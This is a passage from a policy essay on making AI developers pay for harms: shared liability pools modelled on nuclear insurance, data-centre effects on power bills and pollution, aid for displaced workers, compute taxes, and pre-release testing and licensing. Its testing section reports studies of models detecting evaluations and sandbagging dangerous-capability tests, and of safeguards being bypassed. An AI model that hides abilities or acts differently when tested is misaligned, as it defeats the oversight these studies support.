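Google and Meta would be better able to pay damages than most developers, because they earn most of their money from advertising. But shared liability would give them a reason to move their AI work into a subsidiary with few assets, so the law would have to make the parent company liable too.

Friedman would divide the bill according to each developer's riskiness, using a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These measure a developer's size, so a company that doubled its spending on containment would owe the same as before. To reward care, the formula would need to include test results or past incidents. Even then, a reckless developer could ruin a careful one. That is hard to defend as fair and might lead careful companies to leave first.

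He also considers making the other developers pay before the responsible one is bankrupt, for instance if the responsible one is close to a safety breakthrough. That exception looks unwise, since any developer facing bankruptcy would claim to be close to one.

### The nuclear scheme

American nuclear operators already help pay for one another's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of coverage. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, which costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator pays up to $158 million for each of its reactors. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer comes to about $15 billion.

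A 5% surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion, the limit of the industry's liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If damages exceeded that limit, Congress would decide whether to provide more. The Code of Federal Regulations caps the charge at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. Operators must show every year that they could pay, and the regulator can suspend the licence of one that doesn't.

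The only serious test so far was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the first layer. The accident also led operators to set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Reddy attributes this partly to shared liability, which meant one operator's negligence could cost the others money.

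Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators pay nothing for the risk of damage above $16.3 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at roughly $190 billion, though that includes work on the plant itself. The value of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor, while an earlier academic estimate was above $20 million. Defenders reply that operators give up some legal defences in return, so victims of a serious accident don't have to prove negligence.

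*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) takes the nuclear scheme as a precedent and recommends strict but limited liability for AI developers. The limit would need to be very high. If lawmakers copied the nuclear cap, the most our developer could lose would fall from $800 billion to about $16 billion, and outsiders would bear 99.7% of the $5 trillion loss instead of 84%. Lawmakers would do much better to copy the scheme's shared payments and yearly proof of funds.

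### Signs that a scheme is failing

Regulators can check whether premiums reflect safety long before a disaster. If one developer isolates its dangerous tests and another doesn't, but both pay $100 million for the same cover, the insurer isn't measuring safety and the premium gives neither developer a reason to improve. Regulators should also compare the required cover with plausible losses. A developer with a $1 billion policy could tell the public it was fully insured, but the policy would pay only a third of 1% of the losses in the $300 billion disaster discussed earlier.

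Collusion is harder to detect. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements between developers from antitrust law, so that they can share methods and hold one another to common standards. But developers could also use their meetings to delay products, keep prices high, or write standards that no newcomer could meet. Members of a mutual might also be lenient about one another's accidents. An exemption should therefore cover only named kinds of agreement, and developers should have to publish each agreement.

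The last sign is a bailout, or lenders who expect one. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic has $750 billion in computing commitments, so its failure would hurt many other companies. A government might rescue it, and investors who count on that will worry less about the risks it takes. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes federal reinsurance on top of private insurance and an industry pool. An agreed backstop is better than an improvised rescue, provided developers pay for it in advance.

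### Paying before the harm

No fund could pay damages after extinction, because the insurers, the other developers and the government would be gone, along with everyone they owed. An ordinary policy against extinction would be almost free, because the insurer would know it could never face a claim.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, therefore proposed "apocalypse insurance", which would pay everyone at risk in advance. This is close to Nozick's third option, which no developer could afford for a risk as high as 1 in 1,000. Soares called his proposal the policy of a saner world, but he doubts that real governments could run it and wants them to shut down AI development instead.

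In a more practical version, which Trout proposed in 2024, the government would charge developers a premium for the losses that nobody else can cover. The developer worth $800 billion would pay $4.2 billion a year. Like Weil's punitive damages, the premium would make the $2 billion precaution discussed earlier worth buying.

The government could spend the premiums on safety research while the research could still help. But officials would have to estimate the risk, as juries would under Weil's plan, and they would have no claims to check their estimates against.

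## Charging for power, pollution and lost work

Regulators can set charges more easily for measurable, everyday harms than for the risk of a catastrophe, whose size they have to guess. Suppose a data centre's generators release 300 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, and each tonne does $10,000 of harm. That is $3 million of harm a year, or $3 for each of a million residents. Nobody would sue over $3, and no resident could prove that a particular asthma attack came from these generators and not from traffic. A regulator can instead charge the operator $10,000 a tonne. A filter that removes 80% of the pollution would then save the operator $2.4 million a year in charges, so if the filter costs $1 million a year, the operator would install it.

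A charge works better than a lawsuit when the harm is spread thinly across many people, can be measured in units, and can't be traced to a single act. The Hugging Face break-in was the opposite case, because it had one main victim and investigators could reconstruct the attack.

The choice of unit matters too. If the generators produce 60 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, a charge of 5 cents per kWh would also raise $3 million. But the filter would not reduce that bill, so the charge would give the operator no reason to buy it.

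The risk from a training run has no comparable unit. Two runs can use the same amount of computing power, with one producing a harmless translation model and the other producing one that is skilled at hacking. The danger also depends on two things that no meter records: how well the developer contains the model and who gets to use it.

### What data centres have done to electricity bills

Until recently, data centres do not seem to have raised most Americans' electricity bills. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) studied prices in the mainland states from 2015 to 2024 and found that doubling data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5% (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 12.1%). A simple comparison between states could mislead, because data centres may choose states where power is cheap. The study therefore used the length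 of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947, since fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centres follow the cables.

This happens because a grid has large fixed costs. If a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 billion kWh, the network costs customers 10 cents per kWh. If a data centre buys another 2.5 billion kWh and the utility builds nothing new, the cost falls to 8 cents. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a simpler comparison within states found almost none. Watten works for EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies help to fund.

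A separate Rutgers University study, described in the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), also found little effect on household bills. It compared bills in 24 states before and after data centres opened nearby. Bills were about $2 a month higher in postal areas with a data centre, on an average of $164. The gap shrank to 90 cents and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared areas whose bills had been similar beforehand.

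Both studies cover a period ending in 2024, before the largest AI data centres opened, and warn that the future could be different. New demand is cheap to serve when there is spare capacity, but it raises prices when power plants and lines are scarce.

That seems to have happened in the region served by PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and sets the price at auctions usually held about three years ahead. That price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, and would have risen further without a cap, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

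PJM's independent market monitor estimates the data centres' share by working out what the auctions would have cost without them. By its estimate, data centres account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction and 46% of the charges from the last four auctions, Utility Dive reports. For the first big price jump, in the 2025/26 auction, the monitor attributed 63% of the increase to data centres, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) gives a lower estimate, attributing about half of that increase to growing demand, mostly from data centres, and the rest to causes such as retiring power plants and new auction rules.

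These charges reach households after a delay. In the Chicago area, the price of power supply rose by 3 cents per kWh in June 2025, mainly because of the auction. RAP, a non-profit that advises energy regulators, estimates that the increase cost most households $100 to $200 a year. But data centres caused only part of it. Some large customers have long-term contracts that protect them from auction prices, so, as PJM (2026) points out, the $16.4 billion is not the full cost to customers.

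The most detailed forecast is for Texas. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of building all 371 data-centre projects announced in the state by 2030. In its main case, household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October, or an extra $16.40 a month for a family using 1,000 kWh. The estimate ranges from 0.92 to 2.26 cents, depending on the weather and on rules about where gas plants can go. This is closer to a stress test than a prediction, because many announced projects may never open.

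### Making operators pay for the grid

About 68% of the increase in the Texas model comes from higher wholesale prices and 32% from new transmission lines. Making data centres pay for all the new lines would therefore save the family at most $5.20 of the $16.40. More supply would lower the wholesale prices behind most of the rest. In the model, the total increase falls to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants beside the data centres.

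Regulators can do more about the cost of equipment. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, has spread the cost of connecting them over all customers. Its regulators have now ordered the largest utility, Dominion, to create a process for assigning data centres their direct costs, such as new substations, according to E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*.

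Another danger is that a utility builds capacity for a data centre that uses less power than its operator promised. From January 2027, Dominion customers that need 25 megawatts or more will have to pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and 60% of the generation, WYDaily (2025) reports.

Suppose a data centre contracts for 100 megawatts but uses only 40, and serving the full contract costs Dominion $10 million a year for wires and $20 million for generation. If the data centre paid only for what it used, it would pay $12 million and leave other customers to cover the remaining $18 million. Under the new minimums it pays $20.5 million, made up of $8.5 million for wires and $12 million for generation. Other customers could still have to cover $9.5 million, about half of what they would cover without the minimums. Ohio similarly requires large data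 centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, according to Faivre and Cen (2026) in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.

A utility's tariff does not fix the auctions, where customers are already paying for unbuilt data centres. Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in PJM's December 2025 auction was for facilities that did not yet exist. The monitor wants data centres to arrange their own generation or buy it in a separate auction. In November 2026 it joined state consumer advocates in asking PJM to delay its next auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

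Federal regulators have told grid operators to revise how they connect large customers, and some operators have proposed rules for data centres that bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Consumer advocates from five states complain that the federal order for the grid operator PJM does not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

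In March 2026, seven technology companies promised at the White House that their data centres would not raise household electricity costs. RAP notes that the pledge does not change any law, and PJM's monitor says the companies cannot keep it under the current auction rules. A company can pay for its own substation, but it has no simple way to refund millions of households for a higher market price.

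### Air, water and Virginia's tax

Estimates of the harm from pollution are rougher than those for electricity bills. *The Unpaid Toll*, a 2024 paper by Yuelin Han and colleagues, combined forecasts of data centres' power use with a government model that links emissions to illness and early death. It estimated the harm to Americans' health at up to $20 billion a year by 2030, depending on how fast demand grows and which power plants meet it. Local effects can be sharper. *Time* reported in 2025 that University of Tennessee researchers had found a 79% rise in peak nitrogen dioxide levels near Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis, which ran gas turbines on site. However, peak levels are a poor guide to what people breathe over a whole year.

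Data centres' water use is small nationally but can be large locally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, less than half a day of the country's public water supply. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. As Faivre and Cen point out, using a gallon does more harm in a dry place than in a wet one, so a single national charge per gallon would be too high in some places and too low in others.

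In July 2026 Virginia began charging data centres 1.1 cents per kWh, under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). It appears to be the first American tax of its kind. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kWh and owes about $9.6 million. Operators cannot avoid the tax by generating their own power, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

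The tax is badly designed as a charge for pollution, because an operator pays the same tax on a kWh from a diesel generator as on one from a solar farm. The rate may also be too low. If American data centres used 500 billion kWh in 2030, harm of $20 billion would come to 4 cents per kWh.

The state also refunds anything it collects above $600 million a year, which it would reach at about 55 billion kWh. If data centres used twice that amount, the refunds would cut the effective rate to 0.55 cents per kWh, so the rate would fall as the industry grew. The tax expires after two years, and data centres keep their sales tax exemption on equipment (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). The industry had long defended its tax breaks by threatening to leave, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, but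 that threat weakened once other states began considering their own restrictions.

### How much work AI has displaced

Lost work needs a different approach, because a charge equal to the displaced translator's loss would have stopped a useful change. The main question is how much of the gain should go to people like her, and who should pay. The answer depends partly on how many of them there are.

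The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs, and cites AI as a possible cause.

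It is hard to know how much of the gap AI caused, because companies hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates then rose sharply. The decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, too early for AI to have started it. The 1.5 million figure also assumes that the old trend would have continued.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and some may blame AI because it sounds better than weak sales, while others may not mention AI's role. It also leaves out people who were never hired because of AI. Goldman estimates that data centres have meanwhile added 319,000 construction jobs above trend,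 though people laid off from work such as graphic design are unlikely to get them.

Call centres are the clearest case in a single industry. Revelio Labs (2026) reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who leave find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but the timing is only weak evidence that chatbots caused it. The Philippine industry still added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its trade association.

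*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, comes closer to isolating AI's effect. It used payroll records to compare workers inside the same companies, so that a company's general troubles would not distort the result. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Together with the missing white-collar jobs, this suggests that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career, though it does not yet amount to mass unemployment.

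### Helping people who lose work

In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework for job displacement and promised to back it with substantial funds. In the accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes three levels of response. Governments should first collect better data. They should then encourage employment through wage insurance, tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, and training grants. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments should provide long-term income support, perhaps with taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains.

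| Remedy | Who receives the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | People who take a lower-paid job | Gives nothing to people who find no job |
| Retention tax breaks | Employers that avoid layoffs | Pays for some jobs that were safe anyway |
| Income support | Everyone, or everyone on a low income | Very expensive |
| Capital accounts | Everyone, as owners of investments | Slow to build up |
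| Tax on AI use | The government, which can fund the others | Falls on uses that help workers too |

Wage insurance best fits the evidence so far, because most displaced workers can still find some work. If the translator's income drops from $50,000 to $30,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays her $10,000 a year. The United States used to offer this to some older workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade, paying up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) that eligible workers returned to work sooner and that the scheme paid for itself. Wage insurance would help much less if AGI could also do the jobs that displaced workers move into.

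Income support would work even then, but it costs far more. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion, roughly three-fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. Amodei expects rapid growth to create the necessary tax base, but that revenue will not be available if workers are displaced before the growth arrives.

Capital accounts would give everyone investments that rise in value if AI moves income from wages to profits. That makes them a sensible hedge, but an account would need about $300,000 to pay out $12,000 a year at 4%. They would help today's children more than a translator who has just lost her clients.

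Some economists want to tax AI because the tax system favours replacing people. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software, so a company that replaces a worker earning $60,000 saves $4,590 in payroll tax as well as the salary. Faivre and Cen consider a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage. But a token tax falls equally on a client who replaces a translator with AI and on a translator who uses AI to work faster. It also doesn't cover models that a company runs for itself.

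A low tax on AI use would do little harm. The AI service in the earlier example charged $30 for a job the translator would do for $100, so a 5% tax would add $1.50 and the client would still switch. The tax would have to exceed 230% to save her job. Taxes on AI use are therefore better suited to raising money for displaced workers than to keeping them in their old jobs.

### Whether to act before the harm is clear

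In the summer of 2026, economists who often disagree signed a letter called "We Must Act Now". They included Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman, who are on the left, and Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, who usually favour free markets. The signatories wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They said it could displace workers on a large scale and also raise living standards. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" so that society benefits.

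In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, Basharzad replies that the letter's predictions all depend on the word "could". He quotes the economist John Cochrane, who sees AI everywhere except in the statistics on productivity and jobs. He argues that bad policy explains youth unemployment better than AI does, citing Britain's higher payroll taxes and minimum wage. He would wait for clear evidence of widespread harm, because early rules could stifle innovation and protect established companies.

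Basharzad's objection is strong against expensive measures such as a heavy tax on automation, which would cost something even if the job losses never came, but much weaker against wage insurance, which pays out only when someone's wages fall. A government could set up wage insurance now and spend little if he is right. Setting it up takes time, and workers who lost their jobs while Congress debated it would get nothing.

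### When a tax becomes permission

Faivre and Cen, of Carnegie Mellon University, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share its gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for regulators. They argue that each purpose needs its own tax. A tax meant to discourage harm should fall as closely as possible on the harmful activity, while one meant to share the gains can fall on unusually high profits. They also see practical advantages: governments already know how to collect taxes, and the US Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

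Faivre and Cen acknowledge that developers may pass the tax on to customers, lobby for exemptions or move their computing elsewhere. They also note that lawmakers have to define what is being taxed and decide whether a company that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer. They doubt that taxes are suitable at all for privacy and discrimination, because a price implies that some amount of the harm is acceptable.

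The last concern, that a company may treat the tax as a fee and carry on, applies more widely. The best-known evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of the centres started to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, apparently because they now felt they were paying for a service, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

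If a data centre's operator pays the full cost of its power and pollution and still finds the work worthwhile, it should go ahead. But a tax is the wrong kind of rule for risks that no payment can justify. A developer that expects AGI to earn it trillions of dollars would gladly pay a few billion to take such a risk, and could then tell the public that it had paid for the right to do so.

### Computing power as a stand-in for risk

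A government might tax the computing power a training run uses, since nobody can measure the run's risk directly. Officials can count chips, and larger runs tend to produce more capable models, but computing power is a poor measure of danger.

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on computing for a training run, and the government taxes this at 20%, so each pays $200 million. The first takes few precautions, and its model's expected harm is $500 million. The second spends another $50 million on isolating and monitoring its model, which reduces the expected harm to $100 million. The first developer pays too little and the second too much, and the tax gives neither a reason to take precautions.

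The tax on a given model would also shrink over time, while the danger stayed the same. If the computing power needed for the model falls by two-thirds each year, the first developer's run would cost about $111 million after two years, and the tax on it would be only $22 million. The tax would also make computing power more expensive, which would encourage research into training models with less of it. That research would help developers whom the tax does not reach. A tax that applied only above a certain size would give developers a reason to stay just below that size.

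*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes tax credits for safety research and tax surcharges on companies whose AI endangers the public. The credits would reward precautions that a tax on computing power does not reward. But tax officials would have to decide what counts as safety research, as would officials enforcing a pause.

A small tax on computing power still makes sense as a way to raise money. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, at most $10 million for 2026. If developers spent $500 billion a year on computing, a 0.1% tax would raise fifty times as much. A tax that small would hardly affect how anyone trained a model, so it would not matter much that computing power is a crude measure of risk.

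Faivre and Cen also consider lower taxes for developers whose models do well on safety tests. This would reward the careful developer in the example if the tests were hard to game. But if a test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the government should keep the model off the market rather than tax its developer at a higher rate.

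## Testing and approving models before release

Drug companies and aircraft makers must get official approval before they sell a new product. The economic case for treating AI the same way starts from a weakness of taxes and legal damages, which both leave the decision whether to release a model to a developer who may think the danger is small.

### Why a tax fails when people disagree about the risk

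In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can sell its product to everyone in the first of two periods or run a trial with a limited number of users. A bigger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it exposes more people to any harm. In the second period, the developer either releases the product fully or withdraws it.

Suppose an AI model would produce $20 billion of benefits if safe, all going to its developer, and do $300 billion of harm to outsiders if unsafe. The regulator puts the chance that it is unsafe at 10%, and the developer puts it at 2%. On the regulator's estimate, releasing the model has an expected benefit of $18 billion and an expected harm of $30 billion, a net loss of $12 billion.

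The government could wait and tax the developer for whatever harm occurs. The developer would then expect to earn $19.6 billion and pay $6 billion, so it would release the model. It would hold the model back only if it thought the chance of harm was above 6.25%. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the tax works perfectly when the developer and the government agree about the risk but fails when the developer is more optimistic, a weakness that liability shares.

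The government could instead charge the developer in advance for the $30 billion of expected harm. Nobody would pay $30 billion to earn $20 billion, so the developer's optimism would no longer affect the release decision. It would still affect the size of the trial. Suppose adding another 100,000 users to the trial would cause $1.9 billion of expected harm, which the developer would pay as tax, and would raise the chance of a clear result by ten percentage points. The regulator thinks a clear result has a 90% chance of being good, so it values the expansion at $1.8 billion and would not expand the trial. The developer thinks the chance is 98%, so it values the expansion at $1.96 billion and expands the trial.

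To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more. But it cannot observe what developers believe, and every developer would claim to be pessimistic to get the lower rate. A single rate would be right only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator cap the size of the trial, then use the results to decide whether to approve the product or order its withdrawal. Developers who are more optimistic than the regulator want a trial at least as big as the cap, so they all run one of exactly that size, and the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each one is. In the model this produces the best possible outcome, even when the harm would exceed what the developer could pay. Britain's financial regulator has let firms try new products on small groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 others have copied it.

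The result depends on some generous assumptions. The model assumes that the regulator estimates the risk correctly, rather than over- or underestimating it. It also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, which fits disinformation better than hacking, where one copy of an agent may be enough. Finally, it assumes that the regulator can completely undo a release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the AI model.

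### What a test is worth

Suppose a test costs $1 billion, catches 80% of harmful models and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. By the regulator's estimate, the model has an 85.5% chance of being safe and passing, which adds $17.1 billion to the expected gain, and a 2% chance of being harmful and passing, which subtracts $6 billion. After paying for the test, the expected gain is $10.1 billion, compared with zero from withholding the model.

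| Share of harmful models caught | Expected result of testing, then releasing if it passes | Better to test or withhold? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Gain of $13.1 billion | Test |
| 80% | Gain of $10.1 billion | Test |
| 60% | Gain of $4.1 billion | Test |
| 46% | About zero | Little difference |
| 30% | Loss of $4.9 billion | Withhold |

A regulator who trusts a test with a detection rate below about 46% will do worse than one who refuses permission. But even a test with a 30% detection rate is better than releasing the model untested, which loses $12 billion, so the value of a weak test depends on what the regulator would have done without it.

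Testing can also settle the disagreement about risk. If the developer's 2% estimate is right, immediate release is worth $13.6 billion and testing first is worth $16.4 billion, so a developer that had to pay for the harm would want the test too.

### How good the tests are

Nobody knows what share of catastrophic models a test would catch, because no model has yet caused a catastrophe. The indirect evidence is best for hacking, where testers can watch a model do the dangerous task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, many of them critical, and the company knew this before any general release. Winter and Bullock (*Radical Optionality*, 2026) point out that releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

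Testers cannot let a model build a biological weapon to see whether it can, so they rely on questions and partial tasks. Loss of control is even harder to test for, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Today's models are probably better at it.

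Someone can also lower a model's score on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their normal scores on other questions. The models were following instructions, so the experiment is better evidence that a dishonest developer could fake a result than that models do this unprompted. Also in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, and found that further training on a few good examples often brought the ability back. Outside testers can do this only if the developer lets them retrain the model, so an approval law should give them that access.

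Safeguards are another weak point. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed more than seven hours for one model, compared with ten minutes for another released six months earlier. This suggests developers are improving, but a criminal who spent a week on the task could still succeed.

Medical researchers have had decades to improve their tests, but the tests still miss many safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2017 that of 222 new treatments that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 later turned out to have a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public alert. In the example, even with 80% detection, about one in 44 of the models that pass would be harmful. A regulator therefore also needs reports of what happens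 after release and the power to reverse its decision.

### The rules in December 2026

No American law yet requires developers to get permission before releasing an ordinary AI model. Most rules in force make developers describe their own precautions.

| Rule | State of play | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Not by refusing prior approval, but it can order a withdrawal |
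| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| US order of June 2026 | In force; the testing framework is secret | Officially no |
| US export controls | Used against two models in June 2026, then lifted | In practice, yes |
| Anthropic's testing bill | A proposal | Yes, for four kinds of risk |

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest of the laws in force. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU to document them. If a model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, the law presumes it could pose risks to society as a whole. The model's developer must test it, reduce those risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice. According to Winter and Bullock, following it means writing a detailed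 safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's law is similar but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. An earlier version of New York's law would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic was earning about every eight minutes last August. These laws make it easier for outsiders to notice poor precautions, but a developer that honestly publishes a weak plan has largely complied.

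The federal order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners". The public release may be later still. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help design a biological virus would not. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

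The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers refuse to take part or 30 days is too short to find the danger. It also warns that government systems holding sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

The administration finalised the framework in August and has not published it. In September it settled a freedom of information lawsuit with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public cannot easily check the government's tests either. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the Commerce Department's testing body was told to stop publishing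 reports on what leading models can do.

### Export controls as a licence

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release anyway. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had just released the latest versions, and it withdrew them from the public entirely. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the department relaxed the controls on 30 June.

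On 26 June, without waiting for a letter of its own, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, such a request was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

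The legal basis is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting someone use a model counts as an export, given that the department has said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's head of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that he had not needed them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

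The government may have had good reason to worry about these models, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, and outsiders could not tell whether it was acting on evidence or retaliating. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing system, because it was arbitrary and came after the release. The Center imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model, or holding back a competitor of a company his family has invested in. The Center would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government discloses the decision, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it.

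### Anthropic's testing bill

Two days before the letter, Anthropic had proposed its own law. Amodei compares it to the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The law would require a qualified outside body to test models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block only models that posed an unacceptable risk of one of these. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

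The limit to four dangers is the best part of the design, because courts could hold officials to it. The option of private testers is weaker. If developers choose and pay the testers, lenient ones will win more business, which is why Weil prefers insurers. The government could avoid this problem by assigning testers itself and collecting their fees from developers.

When the proposal appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that it went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Washington has since moved closer to it. The Senate draft that would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions has a similar purpose, as does Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for testing by the Department of Energy, but none of the three is law.

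### Queues and a "DMV for AI"

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks compares an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval while China, which would not adopt the same rules, moved ahead. Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers face far more regulation than AI developers and still compete, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The point about China does not answer Sacks, since labelling rules need not delay a model's release.

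The cost of a queue depends on how risky the model is. Suppose a model stays useful for two years before a better one replaces it. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of harm, a year's wait would cost about $8.6 billion in lost benefits. Testing would still be worth about $1.6 billion more than withholding the model, even if the wait did not reduce the harm. But if the chance of harm were only 1%, testing would be worth $0.4 billion more than immediate release, and a queue of little more than two weeks would cancel that gain.

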